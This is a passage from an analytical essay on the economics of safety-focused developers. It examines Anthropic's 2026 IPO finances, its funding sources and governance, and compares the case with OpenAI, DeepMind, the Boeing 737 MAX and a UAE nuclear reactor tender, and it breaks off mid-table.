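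The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as computing power and salaries. It turned negative mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it lacked the computing power to meet customer demand, so the loss does not suggest weak demand. Revenue growth did slow, from more than 100% between the first and second quarters to 47% in the third.

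Anthropic's net losses are mostly an accounting effect. The company raised part of its capital through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth the same amount. If the shares triple in value, Anthropic owes the investor shares worth $3 billion and must record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Charges linked to such financing made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company, but the charge does not bring Anthropic closer to bankruptcy.

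Cash is a better guide to solvency. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Mowshowitz, who read the original prospectus, highlighted how little the company had used of the money it had raised. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, a difference of $9.4 billion over more than five years.

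### Can Anthropic pay for its computing power?

The amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, gives a slightly later total of about $901 billion, with $452 billion due by the end of 2030. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. Those with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth about $250 billion together, require payment even if Anthropic does not use the computers.

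The listing brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees, which raises its cash to about $249 billion if the September balance has not changed. To show roughly how much depends on future sales, the table adds revenue at a constant rate from October 2026 to the end of 2030, starting from the annualised $81 billion that Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reported for 31 October.

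| Yearly revenue | Cash plus revenue to the end of 2030 | After the $452 billion of payments |
|---|---|---|
| $81 billion | $594 billion | $142 billion left |
| $40.5 billion | $422 billion | $30 billion short |
| None | $249 billion | $203 billion short |

The remaining revenue has to cover all other costs. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that rate, revenue of $81 billion a year would leave about $18 billion a year for staff, interest and any computing power beyond the existing contracts.

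Anthropic could therefore probably pay its bills until 2031 without growing, but it would run short if its revenue halved. A further $449 billion falls due after 2030. If sales fell, a state-backed developer might get help from its government, while Anthropic would have to persuade investors to fund it when its prospects looked worse.

### The listing and the share price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. The public offering and a private placement of non-voting shares raised $107.3 billion before trading began. Banks then used an option to buy more shares, raising the total to $119.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). About $2 billion of this went to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

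The private placement supplied $26 billion of the total. All seven buyers, among them Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, sell chips, memory or computing services to the AI industry. Part of their money will probably return to them when Anthropic pays for computing power. If spending on AI fell sharply, these investors would lose sales just when Anthropic needed their support.

The share price has moved a great deal in a short time:

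| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 |

*Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, gives the December price, which values the company at about $1.66 trillion. If the share price falls, Anthropic keeps the cash it already has but raises less from each share it sells next. Employees' shares also lose value, which can make staff easier for rivals to hire.

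State investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second round of about $16 billion, or roughly $4.3 billion. Anthropic's listing raised $107.3 billion, about 25 times the state investors' share. Chinese state investment in DeepSeek therefore does not threaten Anthropic's ability to raise money, although cheap Chinese models could still reduce the revenue Anthropic needs to pay suppliers.

### Where the earlier money came from

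Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main early corporate backers. By March 2025 Amazon had promised $8 billion in total and Google about $3 billion, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. Anthropic raised another $3.5 billion that month. Three much larger rounds followed within 15 months, and sovereign funds took part in at least two of them:

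| Round | Amount | Valuation | Sovereign investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | None |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, MGX (Abu Dhabi) |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | None among the lead investors |

The details come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) and, for the May round, GIC (2026). GIC was one of the two lead investors in February. None of these accounts includes how much each fund invested, so the governments' combined share of Anthropic is unclear. The prospectus total of $141.1 billion is lower than PitchBook's earlier figure of $161 billion, which may include money investors had promised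 but not yet paid.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic was once more selective about Gulf investors. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons, CNBC reported. But an Abu Dhabi state fund bought about $500 million of the shares, with the money going to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

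In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and called it a real downside. But he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wanted the investors to have a financial stake but no control. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, because they would put powerful hardware within an authoritarian government's reach.

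An investor can have influence without votes, as Amodei acknowledged. A company hoping for more money in the next round has a reason to avoid offending the fund that might provide it. His answer was that Anthropic should take only money that came without conditions and refuse any later demands. Outsiders would struggle to check whether Anthropic had stayed independent, since a company can avoid a subject without anyone asking it to.

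The plan also fits poorly with Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not lead in AI. Dividends or profits from selling Anthropic shares could help a Gulf government pay for its own AI industry. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's later case against pausing alone, in which the company also accepts a harm to avoid falling behind less careful rivals. A firm can justify a long series of compromises this way unless it decides beforehand which ones it will refuse.

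Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could have stayed solvent without Gulf money. The two funding rounds that included Gulf investors raised $43 billion in total, mostly from other investors. Without any of that $43 billion, Anthropic would still have had almost $89 billion in June 2026. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company's annual revenue was a small fraction of today's. A large cash reserve may also have helped Anthropic win long-term contracts for computing power. Still, the memo's central claim, that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without this capital, looks weaker in hindsight.

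### What safety research costs

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Figures for the resources a developer devotes to safety are rare.

Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, and the July week was typical, safety research used about $400 million of computing power, or a little over 2% of revenue. Claude would therefore not be 6% cheaper without safety work.

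The 6% estimate covers one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when computing power served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which makes the estimate conservative. The figure also leaves out safety researchers' pay, security staff, delays and refused business. Some of those costs could be much larger. For example, Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars of business in the Pentagon dispute.

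News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to Soni, it is the share of computing power for AI-run research that went to safety, which would be twice safety's share of Anthropic's research computing power overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all research computing power that AI-driven work used, whether or not that work concerned safety.

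On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks. At the average rate for the coming year, about $8 billion of supplier payments fall due in six weeks, whether or not Anthropic trains anything. But it could use the training chips to serve customers, because it has more demand than it can meet. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or almost $7 per dollar spent. Additional customers might bring in less, and some training chips may be unsuitable for serving them, but a short pause could still increase revenue.

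The delay is a much greater threat to Anthropic's place at the frontier than to its solvency. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead if rivals were not delayed.

### Do customers pay for safety?

By September 2026, more than 11,900 business customers had each spent at least $100,000 on Claude over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. These figures do not show whether customers chose Claude because it was safe, because it was capable, or because their software developers liked it.

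The third-quarter slowdown is only weak evidence of what customers care about, because it has several possible causes. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', which would suggest that customers care most about quality. But he also mentions complaints about data retention and possible seasonal effects, and Anthropic had its own safety incidents that summer.

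Tsoy's model suggests that customers will pay mainly for safety work that protects them, such as stopping Claude from deleting their files. A filter against biological weapons could even put off a biotechnology company if it also blocks legitimate questions. Good evidence would come from companies that chose between two equally capable models with different safety records, especially if the safer one cost more.

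Limiting distillation may also reduce Anthropic's revenue, since developers pay for the answers they copy. Investors wanted to know how much of Anthropic's sales came from distillation, but the amended prospectus added no detail about its effect on revenue, according to Asianet Newsable.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a public exchange in which Amodei listed costly choices by Anthropic: strict biological filters, the delay of the Mythos model, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, the Pentagon dispute, and a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the shares outstanding, the contribution was worth about $55 billion at the offer price. The gift reduces what shareholders own, but it doesn't make a model safer or slow its release.

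Amodei was replying to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed opposing evidence, including Anthropic's enormous computing contracts, its spending on faster AI research, its withdrawn promise to pause and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up revenue for some safety measures while spending far more on becoming faster.

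Anthropic's reputation for safety might benefit it more financially by attracting staff than by attracting customers. The company had about 5,300 employees in September, and its revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee. If its reputation persuades a few important researchers to join or stay, that could be worth more than the computing power its safety research uses. Nobody has measured this effect, and high pay and valuable shares also attract these researchers.

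### Founders, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of shareholder votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The public buys Class A shares, which carry votes, but their holders cannot outvote the founders on those matters. Google, Amazon and the buyers in the private placement hold Class N shares, which carry no votes.

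The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share that elects four of the seven directors, so its choices should form a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it can restrain the founders only if enough employees do not side with them. Employees get special votes largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The trust will gain power once enough founders leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust resembles an ordinary governance body more than one with expertise in AI safety.

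Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that this duty could make some investors value the shares less. The sale still set a record, and investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

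The duty allows directors to be cautious but doesn't require much caution. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance their obligations if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic investors own that much. But directors are generally protected if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a sensible person could have made. A court would therefore be unlikely to force Anthropic to release a model or to stop it from releasing one.

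### What Anthropic told investors about speed

The prospectus seems less cautious than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would adopt the rest of Amodei's pacing plan only if the whole industry did. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. The prospect of AI building better AI was one of Amodei's main reasons for asking the industry to slow down.

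Outside researchers at METR have since confirmed that Anthropic is speeding up, estimating in November that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the research threshold in its safety policy, because that threshold concerns a doubling caused by automated research, and more chips or staff may explain part of the increase. Other researchers cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details would help other developers go faster.

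On the day of the listing, Amodei made a broader promise than Mowshowitz had found in the prospectus. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay. This showed that Anthropic would slow down somewhat on its own, although six weeks is far less than the year or two he wants from the industry.

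### Could investors force a change?

Shareholders cannot vote out the founders or choose most of the board, so any pressure from them has to be financial. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a delay. The German account attributes the rise to investors seeing strength in the decision. But on the same day Anthropic joined major MSCI share indexes, which leads index funds to buy its shares, and an analyst forecast further strong growth. This first reaction does not show that investors reward caution, but it is hard to reconcile with them punishing it severely.

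A longer pause would test them more seriously. Most earlier shareholders had to agree not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the co-founders and larger holders for up to a year, so many more shares could come onto the market during 2027. If investors lost faith in a company that was holding back its best models, they could sell, and employees' wealth would shrink.

The founders' 50.1% vote protects Anthropic's safety practices only as long as the founders want to keep them and the company can pay its bills. Anthropic has about $249 billion in cash, so the founders can ignore shareholders who want faster releases. If revenue fell while payments to suppliers continued, Anthropic might need more capital, and new investors could demand changes to the voting rights or the safety policy in return for money. Lenders and suppliers could make similar demands when renegotiating a debt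 or a contract.

### Other firms founded on safety

Anthropic has been unusually successful, so looking at its accounts alone would make survival seem easier than it is. OpenAI, DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence also began with safety among their central aims, and each funded its research differently. Even this group is skewed towards success, because founders who never attracted a wealthy backer left little record.

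OpenAI changed its legal structure as its need for capital grew. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 created a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation with no limit on returns. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, accusing it of betraying its original mission. A federal court dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury trial, and he said he would appeal, according to Gulf News' *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street*.

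In 2023 OpenAI made one of its best-known safety promises, to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more intelligent than people. It broke up the team responsible for that research within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much computing power. OpenAI still builds some of the most advanced AI models and has the second-highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so breaking the promise did not end its safety work.

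DeepMind gave up its independence much earlier. Google bought the London company in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The sale protected DeepMind from bankruptcy. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debts. But DeepMind did not gain lasting control over its work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving it more legal independence. In February 2025, Google dropped its company-wide pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google DeepMind still has the third-highest safety grade, which suggests that a rich owner can preserve safety research while abandoning a limit on how customers use the technology.

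Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024 with two colleagues. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. Its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta a few months later.

That amount is small beside the cost of frontier research. Anthropic used about $5.9 billion of computing power for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because larger companies use so much of their computing power to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts do not support this, since customers used less than a third of its computing power. A firm without customers avoids pressure to release products, but it relies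 entirely on investors' patience while rivals use their revenue to pay for more research.

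## Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airbus and Boeing have competed for decades in an industry where one safety failure can kill hundreds of people. European governments helped Airbus launch its aircraft with loans, while Boeing relied mainly on private capital, although it received subsidies too. The 737 MAX disaster happened after Boeing, the private firm, compromised on safety. Boeing was in a hurry because of competition from Airbus, but that does not explain why it let a single faulty sensor push an aircraft's nose down, or why it left the system responsible out of the pilots' manual.

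### Launch aid and the trade rulings

Launch aid is a government loan for developing a new aircraft, which the manufacturer repays through a charge on each aircraft it delivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government lends €1 billion and receives €2 million per aircraft. It recovers the loan, without interest, after 500 deliveries. If the manufacturer delivers only 200, it repays €400 million and the government loses €600 million. A commercial lender would charge a high interest rate for that risk. Britain, France, Germany and Spain charged Airbus less, and the difference was a subsidy.

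The United States challenged European governments' loans to Airbus, known as launch aid, at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004, and the European Union brought a case against American support for Boeing. In 2011 the WTO's appeals body confirmed that Boeing had lost sales because of launch aid. A year later it found that Boeing had received subsidies that harmed Airbus, including research funding from the space agency NASA and tax breaks from Washington State. The WTO eventually allowed the United States to impose countermeasures of up to $7.5 billion a year and the European Union about $4 billion. These amounts reflect the harm to each competitor rather than the size of the subsidies. In 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend their tariffs for five years.

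Both firms therefore had state support, but in different forms. Through launch aid, governments shared the risk that a new Airbus model would fail, while research grants and tax breaks left most of that risk with Boeing. The 2011 ruling covered loans for the original A320 of the 1980s, not the later version that alarmed Boeing, but state money helped Airbus become a strong enough competitor to build that version.

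### How one order changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces Boeing's response. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgements come from one party, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's emails and presentations.

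Boeing initially saw little threat. In January 2011 the head of its commercial aircraft division, James Albaugh, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, including 130 A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines, a version that Boeing had not yet formally launched.

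Boeing dropped the new design and announced the re-engined 737 in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. An industry analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the 737 about $3 billion. The update would also reach airlines years earlier. Airbus had made the same choice when it put new engines on the A320, so updating an old aircraft was not in itself careless.

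### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training, which would make the new aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines MAX by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7–8% of that profit.

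The new engines made the training goal harder to reach. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits so low that the previous version's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 cm), so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up further, which could make the wings lose lift (a stall). FAA rules also require a smooth response from the controls, but in one test turn pilots felt less resistance as they pulled back.

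Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down if the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, known as the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time.

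In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, because a new flight-control function might have led the FAA to require more training. According to the minutes of their meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. Boeing also rejected an engineer's request for a second, computer-based speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training.

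The House committee's findings show how little of what Boeing learned about MCAS and its sensors reached the FAA before the first crash:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing has no record of sharing the result |
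| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing did not pass on the concern |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed | Hours later the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, without knowing about the change |
| June 2016 | Engineers raised concerns about false sensor data and repeated activation | Boeing did not pass on the concerns |
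| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing told the FAA only after the first crash |

The simulator result mattered most because federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but no rule required it to tell the FAA. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the March 2016 redesign with its request to change the manual.

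In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed it and talked at least one out of it. In 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud charges connected with the MAX. Askell and colleagues expected competition to reward safety when customers can recognise it, but these airlines asked for extra training without knowing about the system that made it important.

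### Two crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots struggled to keep control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

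Indonesia's final report on the first crash listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarised its conclusion that Boeing was the catalyst but the accident would not have happened without other failures. Investigators also blamed inadequate training and maintenance, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. An extra pilot in the cockpit worked out that cutting electrical power to the tail control would stop it, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know.

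Ethiopian investigators described a similar chain of sensor failure and MCAS activation in their interim report of March 2020, and blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but thought their Ethiopian counterparts had given too little attention to the crew's actions. Better maintenance or a different response by the pilots might have prevented one or both crashes. But Boeing had designed the aircraft assuming that pilots would recognise and correct a fault in a system most of them did not know existed.

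In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The American grounding lasted until November 2020.

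By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. That is almost three times the $7 billion it had apparently saved by not designing a new aircraft, and nearly 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest over simulator training. Boeing stayed solvent, even though in January 2021 it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, much of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

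### Competition, management and delegation

No evidence supports dividing the blame into percentages. It is more useful to ask which decisions Boeing needed to make to compete with Airbus.

| Decision | Main cause | Did competition require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | Competition | Probably, if Boeing wanted to keep American's business in 2011 |
| Promise that pilots would not need a simulator | Competition and management | No, although it helped sales |
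| Let one sensor trigger MCAS | Management | No, because each aircraft already had two |
| Leave MCAS out of the manual | Management, with FAA approval | No |
| Keep the simulator result from the FAA | Management, delegation and weak disclosure rules | No |

Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new aircraft instead of the MAX. Competition also put the programme under pressure to save time and money. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut testing of the aircraft's electronics by 2,000 hours.

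But Boeing could have afforded more caution. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares and $17.4 billion on dividends, according to research by the economist William Lazonick that the House committee cites. Money could not have made up for the years a new design would have taken, but it could have paid for more testing or for the discount to Southwest. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and recommended simulator training.

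Boeing's earlier 787 is also evidence that competition with the A320neo does not fully explain the MAX's problems. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery fires. American accident investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA had overseen it inadequately, much as the committee later found with the MAX. Boeing had begun the 787 years before Airbus launched the A320neo, so these weaknesses existed before the competitive pressure of 2011.

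Delegation made the mistakes harder to catch. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether aircraft meet its rules. At least four of these representatives knew about the 10-second reaction and did not report it. One also agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

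Government inspectors alone might not have been enough. The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash, and concluded in a draft report that Boeing had complied with the rules. FAA managers had also overruled their technical experts in favour of Boeing on other safety questions. Inspectors needed a right to see worrying test results, and managers who would support them when they objected.

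Boeing's management therefore bears the largest share of responsibility. It could have put new engines on the 737, designed MCAS to use both sensors and told pilots about the system. At worst, this would probably have meant simulator training, some delay and a lower profit per aircraft. Competition made the shortcuts attractive, and the FAA was less likely to notice them because it had delegated certification work to Boeing.

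Launch aid is a more distant cause, because a private competitor with an equally efficient aircraft would have put Boeing under the same pressure. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that Boeing was responding to lower safety standards at Airbus, as it would have been in a race to the bottom.

Both firms needed regulators' approval before they could sell an aircraft, and both knew that regulators could ground it afterwards. These powers did not stop the MAX from entering service, but they limited how long Boeing could sell an unsafe aircraft. Having several regulators also helped, because China, Europe and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

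### COMAC's attempt to enter Europe

The same system now constrains COMAC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer with much stronger state backing. COMAC built the C919 to compete with the A320 and the 737. The aircraft has carried passengers in China since May 2023, and in August 2026 Air China began flying the C919's first regular international route, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar. Neither American nor European regulators have approved the aircraft. Boursorama's *Avion C919* reports that the head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had said European approval was two to five years away.

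European pilots were finishing their test flights of COMAC's C919 in July 2026, and unnamed sources said the pilots had found no major hardware risks, according to Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*. There was still no clear date for approval. The first C919s are having their first deep maintenance checks, which should show how durable the aircraft is. European regulators are interested in the results, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*.

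Approval would help COMAC even outside Europe. In *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*, Chen (2026) reported that an executive at Malaysia Aviation Group said Western certification would increase the C919's opportunities. A state that gives a manufacturer capital and domestic customers still cannot give it a foreign regulator's approval.

Up in the Sky's *Concurrent Airbus A319 voert bijzondere test uit* (2026) claims that China is pressing EASA to approve the C919, including through Airbus, but it offers little evidence. Such pressure is plausible because Airbus sells many aircraft in China, and it would seriously test EASA's independence.

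Besides certification, COMAC has difficulty with production. It delivered 15 C919s in 2025 against a target of 75, according to HotNews.ro's *Avionul cu care China vrea să concureze Boeing și Airbus*. Indulgexpress' *China’s C919 goes global* reports another eight in the first half of 2026. COMAC wants to build 200 a year by 2029, more than 12 times the 2026 pace. It also buys its engines from a Franco-American joint venture, so foreign governments could restrict its production as well as its sales.

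EASA's rules protect a careful manufacturer from a subsidised competitor that skips safety work, because European airlines cannot fly the cheaper aircraft until EASA certifies it. AI developers have much less protection. A company outside China can usually download a Chinese open-weight model without waiting for any regulator to test it.

### How aircraft differ from AI models

Aircraft accidents are hard to hide. Investigators recover wreckage and flight recordings, and international rules let other countries join the investigation. For example, Australia appointed a representative to the Indonesian inquiry, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Harm from an AI model may be spread across many users or look like ordinary human error, and companies can keep some incidents private. A regulator might therefore need much longer to connect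 two AI failures than the three days the FAA took to ground the MAX after the second crash.

Aviation regulators also have agreed tests, in which they can specify a manoeuvre, measure the force on the controls and compare a pilot's reaction with a time limit. AI developers have no comparable tests for whether a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Agreed tests still have limits, since Boeing could meet the FAA's rules for the MAX while relying on a false assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

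AI developers do much of their own safety testing, as Boeing's representatives did. The METR evaluators at Anthropic are more independent because an outside organisation employs them, although Anthropic chose them. Boeing's failure to pass on the simulator result suggests that evaluators should have a duty to report dangerous findings to a regulator, as well as permission to publish them.

Liability is also clearer for aircraft than for AI models. Airlines knew which manufacturer had sold them the MAX and what the grounding cost them. Southwest was reportedly losing about $2.3 million a day on its 34 grounded aircraft, and Boeing later agreed to compensate it. When an AI model causes harm, the developer, the company that adapted the model and the user may each blame the others.

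Even in aviation, the financial penalty came late. Investors did not force Boeing to fix the MAX after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people. Boeing's shares rose about 15%, from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one.

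## The 2009 reactor contract in the United Arab Emirates

In December 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered four nuclear reactors from a South Korean consortium. Areva of France had offered a reactor with more safety equipment at a much higher price. Governments controlled both of these bidders, while the third was a private group. The sale is therefore a useful test of whether a customer will pay for more safety than its own rules require, and of how state money affects competition.

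### Three bids

Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which the Korean state controls, led the winning group and offered its APR1400 reactor. Its partners included Hyundai, Samsung and the American reactor company Westinghouse. Areva bid with two French energy companies, GDF Suez and Total, and offered a larger reactor, the EPR. America's General Electric (GE) and Japan's Hitachi led the third group, according to MEED's *South Koreans win UAE nuclear deal* (2009).

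The buyer was the new Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC). A team of 75 experts spent a year judging the bids on safety, deliverability, contract compliance, staff development and price, according to Nawah's *Prime Contractor Selection*. The list does not show how much each criterion counted.

### How much cheaper was the Korean reactor?

Reports of the Korean price range from $18.6 billion to $40 billion. *Korea nuclear exports* (Berthélemy and Lévêque, 2011) takes the $18.6 billion figure from KEPCO's annual report. ENEC's figure was $20.4 billion, and the Korean government expected another $20 billion from running and maintaining the reactors for 60 years, which explains the $40 billion headlines (Dunlop, 2009, *SKorean-led group wins 20.4-billion-dollar UAE nuclear deal*). It is unclear why the $18.6 billion and $20.4 billion figures differ.

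The French price is harder to establish. Atomic Insights' *South Korean Consortium Wins UAE Reactor Deal* relayed a report that the Korean bid was $16 billion lower than the French one. *The EPR in Crisis* (Thomas, 2010) cites Korean media reports that it was almost 30% lower per kilowatt of capacity. The table shows the French price implied by each claim, assuming a Korean price of $20.4 billion for 5,600 megawatts and a French bid of three 1,650-megawatt reactors.

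| Reported gap | Implied French price | French price per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
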